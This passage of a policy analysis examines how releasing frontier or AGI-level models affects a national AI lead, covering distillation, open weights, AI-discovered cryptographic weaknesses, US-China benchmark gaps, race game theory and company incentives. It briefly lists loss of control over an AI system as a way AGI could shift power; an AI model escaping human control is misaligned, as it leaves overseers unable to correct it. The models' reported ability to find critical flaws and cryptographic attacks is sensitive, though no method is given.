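A release also shows a rival's researchers that the goal is reachable, which can save them years of doubt about what to fund. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that did better on hard problems by reasoning at length before it answered. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning and didn't publish the training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and explained how it had trained the model. Keeping the method secret had protected OpenAI's lead for only about four months. DeepSeek may well have been working on the idea already, so it is hard to say how much time o1's release saved it.

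Publishing a method gives away more. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which uses codes based on hard problems about grids in many dimensions. Governments want to move to these codes because quantum computers, which are still under development, are expected to break the older ones. Unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind two of the American standards (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). Anyone, including a rival's code-breakers, can now download the papers.

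The encryption attack that Anthropic published has almost no immediate military value to a rival state. It needs a large quantum computer and beats older attacks only on keys far bigger than anyone uses. Reviewers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that it was completely impractical, because the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. A group of outside cryptographers expects people to improve the attack soon, but it isn't yet known whether any improvement could threaten the real standards. Anthropic had shown drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers before it published, so this was a considered release.

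### Losing a secret that nobody copies

Intelligence services collect security flaws that software makers don't know about, and use them to break into foreign computers. If a company releases a model that is very good at finding flaws, defenders all over the world can find and repair them, and the services lose that access even if no rival learns anything about AI. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, by Anthropic's account, a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. At least one intelligence service had probably been using some of them.

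Rivals' spies also lose the security flaws they exploit, so the net effect depends on which state relied on them more. A state with excellent hackers and poorly protected companies could lose a source of intelligence and still be safer overall.

Something similar may have happened to encryption in late 2026. On 2 December, the NSA, the US code-breaking and code-making agency, and two other government offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The White House repeated this assessment the next day in a statement about a meeting with AI companies, according to the broadcaster CNA.

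A US official said that the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice results, according to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't name the companies, but the Financial Times did on 3 December, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed it two days later in a joint statement. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to make public and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

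The government's descriptions of the danger differed. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a separate NSA press release that called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements can be true if the attack is real but still difficult or expensive to carry out. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, took roughly that view. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that he called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

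Neither the companies nor the government has said which codes are affected, but outsiders quickly made guesses, several of which Soghoian collects. Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of encryption on today's web. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the codes flagged in the NSA guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve was broken, in the cryptographer's technical sense of the word. Officials have not confirmed any of this, though the chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid".

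A rival's mathematicians therefore learned within about four days that a weakness exists and roughly where to look, although nobody published the attack. They also know that two companies' models independently found weaknesses of this kind, which makes it more likely that a third model could. OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar point when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

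It is unknown whether a state had already found these weaknesses and kept them secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had found them years ago and was using them to read foreign messages, but he has no evidence that it had. The agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and it guards its code-breaking successes closely. The British official's description of the discovery as new is slight evidence against the idea, since an ally of the NSA was unlikely to say otherwise. A similar suspicion arose in 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about a serious flaw called Heartbleed for at least two years and had exploited it. The NSA denied this.

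If the NSA was using the weaknesses, it is now helping to end its own access, because the method won't work on anyone who moves to the new codes. If it wasn't, the United States got an early warning and lost nothing. In either case, the companies were able to reveal a method that the government might have wanted to keep secret. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian doubts that the procedure covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

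A rival that worked out the method would have many messages to use it on, both old and new. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies store encrypted messages they can't yet read, in the hope of reading them later. No upgrade can protect a message that somebody has already copied. Newer messages will also be exposed for a while. According to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new codes in the first half of 2027, but American and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as the general goal. The exposure is smaller in some places. In Britain, about 70 percent of internet traffic already has the newer protection, the NCSC's technical chief said in The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026).

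Both companies tested their models for this ability before releasing them. If they had released the models without testing them, any customer who asked might have found the same weaknesses before the government was warned or anyone had time to change codes. The companies now say they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop such attacks. Those safeguards would offer little protection in an open-weight release.

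### How much of the lead each channel passes on

A national lead is a length of time, so one way to compare these channels is by how much time each would save a rival.

A rival state would save the most time by downloading the model's weights. It could match that model's capabilities almost as soon as the weights were released, although a shortage of chips may still leave it far behind in how much it can use the model. The home state would regain its lead with its next model, unless the rival could use the released AGI for its own AI research and build a successor just as quickly.

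A complete published method would be the next most useful thing after the weights for a rival with plenty of chips. Training a model with it would take months, but the method could be more useful than the weights in the long run. It would be of very little use to a state without the chips to train a frontier model.

A rival gains a smaller part of the lead through distillation, but it keeps what it gains. Distillation works best when the public can use the model freely. A restricted release would give the rival less to copy, because the model would have fewer users and the company would know more about who they are.

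A rival with an account can use most of the model's ability until the developer closes the account. The rival keeps whatever the model has already produced or obtained for it, such as software, research results or stolen documents. With today's models, an account is probably less useful to the rival than distillation, which means training its own model on the released model's answers. With AGI, the account could be more useful, because a few months of expert help with AI research might improve the rival's own models more than distillation would.

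Knowing that AGI is possible would save a rival the least time, and it is also the hardest thing to keep secret. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their cryptographic methods, but the public still knew within days that the discoveries existed. Repairing security flaws gives the rival no AI capability, so it doesn't belong in this ranking, though it could narrow a lead in espionage.

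## How large is the national lead, and would it last without a release?

By most measurements, the best Chinese models are about four to seven months behind the best American ones. It is much harder to say how much that lead matters, or whether it would last if American companies did not release their strongest models.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The gap has averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

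These figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some models, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its own closed. But the strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so the lag is a rough guide to China's position. A direct comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

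The lag in months also depends on how we measure it. Epoch gives 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. That score falls between those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier, and GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, so the lag is five or eight months depending on which model we compare it with. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through the scores. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gap of 8 points is about seven months of progress, not four. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is above its central estimate for GPT-5.5.

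In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI examined two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On the simulated 32-step network attack, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It warns that these tests don't measure other capabilities or show whether open models will match the large jumps that American models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for a newer model, GLM-5.3, but Epoch used different tests, so it isn't clear that the gap has widened.

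CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber tasks but six months behind overall. CAISI's results suggest that well-known public tests overstate the model's ability. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A developer can train a model on problems like those in a public test, or on the problems themselves, which raises the model's score more than its ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares a wider range of public and private tests and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults may make the models look worse than they are.

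By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report says the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The previous year's edition took its figure from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. If the new figure does too, it measures which answers people prefer, and people can like two models equally even if one is much better at hard technical work. A percentage on that scale also can't be converted into a lead in months. The direct tests are a better guide to the size of the lead.

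None of these measurements covers unreleased models, so the true American lead may be several months longer. They also compare only the quality of models, not how many copies each country can run. More fundamentally, American companies were selling access to most of their best models throughout this period. The lags are therefore evidence of how long a lead lasts with public hosted access, and nobody has measured how long it would last without that access.

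### Why a short lead might be enough

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military strength as possible first-mover advantages. A country would normally need years to gain most of these, so a lead of a few months would matter on its own only if something happened unusually fast.

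The leader might turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance by building a decisive weapon. It would have to design the weapon, produce enough of it, be confident that it works, and be willing to use it or threaten to, all before the rival caught up. Six months might be enough for a cyber weapon, which is software, but probably not for a new generation of missiles or submarines. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't disarm the Soviet Union, which suggests that a four-year monopoly on a powerful weapon need not produce lasting dominance. This example doesn't rule out that a decisive weapon could work, though, because the United States had few bombs at first and a public tired of war.

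The stronger argument for a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses Eth and Davidson's estimate that automating this research could make software progress three to six times as fast. If the speed-up is threefold and the rival is six months behind, the leader makes 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace while the rival builds its first AGI. The rival then automates its own research and needs another six months to match that progress, but by then the leader has advanced further. The rival is still six months behind, but the difference between the two countries' systems has tripled.

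If the leader had published its weights after one month, it would have gained only three months' worth of ordinary progress by then, and the rival could have started automating at once. A release would do the most damage to a lead in this situation, but the leader can also benefit without one, because its own researchers are the users. The arithmetic assumes that both sides have equal computing power and that slow experiments don't hold up the research. If experiments do hold it up, the speed-up could be much smaller.

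### Why a lead might fade anyway

A follower can usually catch up with fewer resources than the leader needed. It knows which goal is reachable, it can hire people who have worked on the problem, and it can avoid the leader's mistakes. DeepSeek, for example, quickly matched OpenAI's o1. CNAS evidently expects AGI to be copyable, since it advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A company that withheld its AGI would slow some of this copying but couldn't stop a rival from inventing the same thing.

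CNAS also argues that neither country would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI. A country that built it would still have to find valuable tasks that the system could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this might not always work. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects that follow. Loss of control could weaken the country that was ahead.

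CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. A premature release would shorten or eliminate the phase in which only one country has AGI. But CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can observe when AGI emerges. A government might then have trouble knowing when its period of sole possession had begun, let alone how to use it. CNAS calls its analysis "informed speculation", and the same is true of most of this literature.

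The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known historical argument against the importance of being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies (those that many industries can use, such as electricity and computers) through their whole economies than by inventing them or dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and training ordinary mechanical engineers, and it became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in several parts of electronics, but the United States computerised more of its economy and remained the leading economy.

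If AGI follows this pattern, a head start of a few months matters little. Sytsma cites figures showing that smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption, and they were fairly easy to adopt. A country could easily get AGI six months after its rival and still be the first to use it widely. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it, which would favour the United States.

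Ding's argument rests on only a few cases, and in all of them people had to learn to use the new technology. An AGI could do some of the work of adoption itself, by rewriting a company's software or training its staff, so it might spread much faster than electricity did. His argument is also about economic power over decades, and a sudden military advantage could matter much sooner.

### RAND's model of two blocs

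In a RAND report, Sytsma models a leader and a follower to work out when a lead would fade and when it would grow. The model tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely each uses it (deployment), and how much hardware each has to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two are level and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

When hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps determine the result. Once the initial head start is over, they change each year as follows:

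change in *q* = *kq* + *bd*

change in *d* = *rq* − *sd*

Here *q* is the quality gap and *d* is the deployment gap. *b* measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and *r* measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. *s* is the rate at which the deployment gap closes by itself as the follower also adopts the technology. The most important number, *k*, is negative if the follower copies the leader's technology faster than the leader can build on it, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the copying.

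If *k* is positive, the lead grows. This is the route through leading-edge AI, often called an intelligence explosion.

If *k* is negative, the lead can still grow through wide deployment. Write *k* as −*f*, where *f* is the rate at which copying closes the quality gap. The lead then grows if:

*br* > *fs*

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves AI and better AI attracts more use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. In one of Sytsma's examples, *f* and *s* are both 0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.1. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, *f* and *s* are both 0.2, and *b* and *r* are both 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly.

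Growing use will eventually fill the available data centres, and then the hardware gap limits the deployment gap. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, which allows more use, more learning and more income. If investment responds quickly to income, the lead grows when:

*bm* > *f*(*n* − *m*)

Here *m* is how strongly extra income speeds up hardware growth, and *n* is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself. In the second example, *m* is 0.1 and *n* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. A chip shortage slows this leader, but it slows the poorer follower more.

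Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. With a six-month head start, the lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These results depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Sytsma let *k* vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *k*. The other 82, roughly 5 percent of the runs without an explosion, got there through deployment and hardware alone.

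The model also assumes that AGI can replace any human worker and stays under control, and Sytsma says the results aren't precise forecasts. The model is more useful for showing what to look for than for estimating how likely a lasting lead is.

The model has no variable for a release, but its upper value for *k*, 0.5, rests on Sytsma's guess that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress stays unavailable to the follower. If a release cut that share to a twentieth, the same calculation would give a *k* of about 0.1. The quality gap would then take nearly seven years to double instead of about 16 months, not counting any help from deployment.

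### How a release could build the lead

If national power comes from using AI widely, a government that keeps AGI off the market may lose the lead it is trying to protect, even if the country's best model stays slightly ahead. A withheld system earns no money from customers, so its developer has less to spend on chips and on the next model. Hospitals, factories and small firms don't learn how to use it. The developer also learns less about where it fails, because a few hundred vetted users won't try as many things as a hundred million ordinary ones. Rivals keep working, and foreign customers who can't buy the American system may build their businesses on a Chinese one.

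American policy already follows some of this reasoning, treating foreign use of American AI as part of the lead. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications, so that other countries depend on American technology instead of a rival's. The government's AI action plan from the same month also encourages open-weight models, partly because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide.

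This is a serious objection to the claim that a release hands the lead to rivals, and it is probably right for ordinary commercial models. But most of the benefits don't require the widest possible release. In Sytsma's model, the leader benefits from a gap in deployment, so use in the United States and allied countries helps it, while equal use in China cancels that benefit. Selling hosted access mainly at home and to allies could bring in the money and most of the learning. An open-weight release brings in much less of either, because users can run the model without paying the developer or letting it see what went wrong.

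Sytsma also simulated a follower that tries to shut the leader out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules. The follower starts once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength effort prevented a hundredfold gap in 14.5 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion and 0.6 percent of the cases with one. Foreign markets therefore matter somewhat on the deployment route and hardly at all on the intelligence explosion route. They would probably matter more if the follower acted before the leader had become so rich.

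The objection is weakest if AI research speeds itself up. The developer could then use AGI internally to build something better, without needing to learn from millions of customers. It would still need money for chips, but investors might supply that if they believed the developer was far ahead. So the case for releasing AGI early depends on the same uncertain number, *k*, as the case for a lasting lead.

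### When racing beats restraint

Governments may act on a first-mover advantage whether or not it exists. Abraham and colleagues model this as a game between two countries that have the same information. Each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to show restraint or to race. Racing means developing AGI faster with less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first. The game has four quantities:

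- *A* is the value of getting AGI first.
- *B* is the value of getting it second, by adopting what the other country built. It is smaller than *A*.
- *x* is the chance that a country showing restraint still gets there first when the other races. It is less than 0.5.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either one races, such as a catastrophic accident or misuse.

If both countries show restraint, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If one of them races alone, its chance of being first rises to 1 − *x*, but it also bears the cost *c*. Racing is therefore better against a restrained rival when:

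(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* > 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*

Moving *c* to the right and everything else to the left gives the condition:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the extra value of winning. If the rival is already racing, this country bears the cost *c* whatever it does, so *c* drops out of the comparison. Racing is then better whenever *A* is greater than *B*.

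With the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 40, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10, the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than 10. The table shows what one country can expect.

| This country's choice | If the other shows restraint | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 70 | 48 |
| Racing | 72 | 60 |

Racing gives the better result in both columns, so both countries race and get 60 each, although each would get 70 if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* rises to 15, a country that races alone gets only 67, and restraint becomes stable as long as each country trusts the other. A country that expects the other to race will still race.

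Abraham and colleagues don't discuss release, but their condition can be applied to it. Suppose both countries expect the winner to make AGI widely available, so that the value of coming second rises from 40 to 60. The left side falls to 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, and restraint becomes possible again. Conversely, a country that promises to keep AGI for itself makes coming second worse and gives its rival more reason to race, so withholding AGI could protect an existing lead and still make the race more dangerous.

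The result changes somewhat if AGI could arrive in any of many rounds. Let *p* be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. Let *C* be what a country earns in such a round if both show restraint, and *F* what it earns if it races alone. If each country sticks to one strategy, restraint is stable when:

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

With the original numbers, the part in square brackets is 2. If *p* is 0.9, a country has to earn at least 0.22 more per round from restraint than from racing alone. If *p* is 0.5, it has to earn at least 2 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. In practice, a country that races may well earn *more* in the meantime because it has better products to sell, and then this condition fails. Restraint could still last if each country could detect racing and would respond by racing itself.

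The game assumes that governments control the pace of their companies, but people who worry about a premature release doubt that they do. It also combines the value of inventing AGI with the value of using it. If the follower can learn from the leader's mistakes and use the technology better, *B* could exceed *A*, and there would be no first-mover advantage to race for.

### A six-month lead under three policies

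A simple calculation with assumed numbers shows how the form of a release and the speed of adoption together affect the lead. An American company finishes an AGI, and a rival state needs six more months to build an equal system by itself. If the company immediately offers public hosted access, the rival can train on the system's answers and catch up after four months. If the company publishes the weights, the rival has the system running after one month. American agencies and firms need four months to put the system to work in every case, but if the company withholds it from the public, only the government and selected firms use it.

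The home state's period of exclusive use is the number of months until the rival puts an equal system to work, minus the number until the home state puts its own to work. If the result is negative, the period is zero. The table shows this period for a rival that can use its system immediately and for one that, like the home state, needs four months.

| Policy | Rival has an equal system after | Exclusive use if the rival needs no time to adopt it | Exclusive use if the rival needs four months |
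|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Public hosted access | 4 months | 0 months | 4 months |
| Open weights | 1 month | 0 months | 1 month |

The figures for hosted access slightly favor the home state, because they exclude anything the rival does through accounts during the first four months.

On these assumptions, offering hosted access shortens the period of exclusive use by two months if the rival adopts the system as slowly as the home state does, and publishing the weights shortens it by five months. But public use might help the home state adopt the system faster. If that cut its adoption time from four months to two, the home state would have as much exclusive use with hosted access as it would if the company withheld the system, and far more of its people would be using it. Publishing the weights would still leave the home state worse off.

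Slow adoption can reduce a national lead more than any release would. If the United States built AGI six months before a rival and withheld it, but American institutions needed a year to put it to work and the rival needed only four months, the rival would be using its own AGI after ten months, two months before the United States.

Adoption time also varies with the use. An AI company can use a new model for its own research within days, and a spy agency that already has the right tools might need only a few weeks. In those fields, withholding the model would preserve nearly all six months of exclusive use, while an open-weight release would leave a month at most if the rival's specialists were equally quick. Hospitals, schools and factories may need years, so in most of the economy the home state would probably get little or no exclusive use under any of the three policies, unless the rival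 were just as slow to adopt.

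## Why would a company release such a system, and why might it hold back?

Unless a government intervenes, the company that builds AGI decides whether to withhold it, sell access to it or publish its weights. In its paper on who will make money from AI, CNAS lists four markets that AI companies pursue: businesses, consumers, governments, and their own use of their models, which earns money indirectly. A company has to release a model to sell it to businesses or consumers, but it can supply a government through a restricted release and use the model itself without releasing it. When it releases the model therefore depends on what it expects to earn from customers and what it could gain by keeping the model to itself.

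### Revenue and the cost of computing

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and published its accounts, which show the financial pressure on it unusually clearly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), $72.4 billion of the loss was a non-cash charge caused by a rise in the company's own valuation. The operating loss was $693 million. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, or 55 percent of revenue, down from 201 percent a year earlier.

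Companies book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in Anthropic's agreements over the coming decade, some of them conditional. That averages up to about $80 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), or about $46 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic needs much higher sales to pay for the capacity, and it probably can't get them without better models.

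A company like Anthropic can afford a short delay. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20 percent from its second-quarter rate, releasing it a month late would cost the company about $770 million in sales. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A delay would be much more serious if it permanently lost the company customers to a rival.

All these revenue figures come from Anthropic's filing. The press often quotes annualised figures, which project a short recent period over a whole year. These are less reliable, and Anthropic left its own annualised figure blank in the filing. OpenAI has not yet published comparable accounts. Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026, but relied on unnamed sources.

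### Rivals, investors, customers and staff

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median stay at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index was about seven weeks. A company that waits two months to release the world's best model may therefore no longer have the best one. Releases have also become more frequent, according to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026), which put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023.

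A company that is about to raise money would like to show investors its best model first. Several companies have been in that position. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and OpenAI is likely to follow Anthropic next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*. Valuations can change quickly in the weeks before a listing. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes investors who valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. Those figures come from press reports, since the filing gives no valuation. An accident just before a listing could cause a similar drop, so a company might also become more careful.

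Anthropic's founders will have some protection from impatient shareholders, because seven of them will control 50.1 percent of the votes. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

Early customers can become very valuable, which gives a company a reason to launch before a rival signs them up. The customers Anthropic had in 2025 were bringing in about nine times as much revenue a year later. But customers can also give a company a reason to wait. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often know too little about a product to judge its safety. A company that sells mainly to banks therefore has more to lose from a badly protected model than one that sells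 chatbot subscriptions. Neither kind of customer is likely to ask how a launch would affect the national lead.

Recruitment and reputation are also reasons to release, though nobody has measured how much they matter. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best researchers like to work with one another at the laboratories making the most exciting advances. A public launch shows potential recruits where those advances are happening. It also lets a company claim credit for a historic achievement. If OpenAI had kept GPT-6 Astra secret, a rival could have been the first to announce AGI.

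### Why some developers give their models away

Developers of open-weight models earn little directly from the weights, so they need another reason to publish them. A company that is behind can attract users who would otherwise pay for a better model. It may also earn its money from something that cheap AI makes more valuable, such as cloud computing or advertising. A free model also hurts competitors, because they can't charge much for one that is only slightly better.

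Within about three weeks in April 2026, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released open-weight models. R&D World reports that DeepSeek later made a 75 percent discount on its hosted V4-Pro permanent. A million output tokens then cost $0.87, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. CNAS considers it very uncertain how much of the market such "good enough" models will capture. It wants the United States to support its own open-weight developers so that Chinese companies don't win these users by default.

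An open-weight developer can hurt a competitor most by publishing soon after that competitor starts charging for a similar ability. This makes it a likely source of the second AGI, but a less likely source of the first. If it did build AGI first, it would have a strong reason to sell access rather than give away what might be the most valuable product in the world. That reason would matter less to a developer that believed in openness on principle, or to one whose government wanted to wipe out a rival's lead.

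### A game between two companies

A small game with invented numbers shows how competition could lead to a release that nobody wants. Two American companies, A and B, finish an AGI in the same week. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release it now or wait six months while the government prepares. The customers are worth 100 in total. If the companies release at the same time, they get 50 each. If only one releases now, it gets 80 and the other gets 20, because many customers stay with the first system they use. Releasing now also costs a company 10, because it has to finish its safeguards in a hurry.

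| What the companies do | Company A gets | Company B gets | Time the state has to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 | 6 months |
| A releases, B waits | 70 | 20 | None |
| A waits, B releases | 20 | 70 | None |
| Both release | 40 | 40 | None |

If company B waits, company A gets 70 by releasing and 50 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 40 by releasing and 20 by waiting. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. So both release and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. The state then has no time to prepare. A promise to wait wouldn't help unless someone could enforce it, because each company would gain by breaking it.

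Let *S* be the share that a company gets by releasing alone, and *c* the cost of releasing early. If the other company waits, releasing gives *S* − *c* and waiting gives 50. If the other company releases, releasing gives 50 − *c* and waiting gives 100 − *S*. In both cases, releasing is better when:

*S* − 50 > *c*

With the numbers above, 30 is greater than 10, so both companies release. If *c* rose to 35, a company would get 45 by releasing alone, less than the 50 from waiting, and 15 by releasing alongside the other, less than the 20 from waiting. Both would then wait. A government could raise *c* by making companies liable for harm or by refusing to buy from those that release too early. It could also ask for a delay, but a request alone would not change the payoffs.

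The result would also reverse if customers could switch so easily that *S* fell below 60. The evidence on switching is mixed. The company at the top of Epoch's index changes often, which gives customers reasons to switch, but the growth in spending by Anthropic's existing customers suggests that many of them stay.

The game also assumes that the companies finish at the same time. If A knew that B was a year behind, A could wait six months and still be first. In practice, companies can't see each other's unreleased models, so a company with a comfortable lead may still rush.

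### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising to study how people behave under this kind of pressure. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, openly or in secret. A facilitator works out the results. Research leads step by step to "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI, and a team that reaches it rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe.

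The paper covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the company teams almost always ended up racing. As they approached the most advanced AI, they ignored safety until the very end or tried to make governments pay for it, although they had spent much of the game telling those governments how important safety was. In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy its system the choice of delaying because of safety concerns, but no team ever chose to delay.

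These games are weak evidence about real companies. The findings come from the pooled recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and ran it, and who had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Only four games were for AI companies. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting might have meant losing the chance to deploy it, whereas a real company can wait and launch later. The slowness of the government teams is also partly an assumption, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

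Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to, so one might have expected them to be more cautious than most executives. Players sometimes agreed to pause development before anyone had built AGI, and those games often went better. It may be easier to hold back before a system exists than after a team has paid for it. Deploying a system in the game didn't necessarily mean selling it to the public, so the exercise is better evidence about haste than about public release.

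### Why the system might be worth more inside the company

The commentary in AI Frontiers describes a "hidden frontier" of models more capable than anything on sale. A company whose model can do the work of engineers and researchers has a reason to keep it to itself, because competitors could use it to catch up. In 2025, Google already had an internal coding assistant trained on its private data, and AI was writing more than a quarter of the company's new code. The commentary predicts that exclusive use will become more valuable as models approach human level at technical work. Companies might then never release some of their most important systems.

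A company also has a limited number of chips, and it can't use the same chip for customers and research at once. Suppose that in the two-company game, a company that waits can use its chips for research worth 25, which it gives up if it serves customers instead. The total cost of releasing now then rises from 10 to 35, so both companies wait. The state gets its six months without acting, but it can use them only if it knows that the systems exist.

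Anthropic evidently thinks such research is very valuable. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that keeps its best model for research can still earn revenue by selling the previous one.

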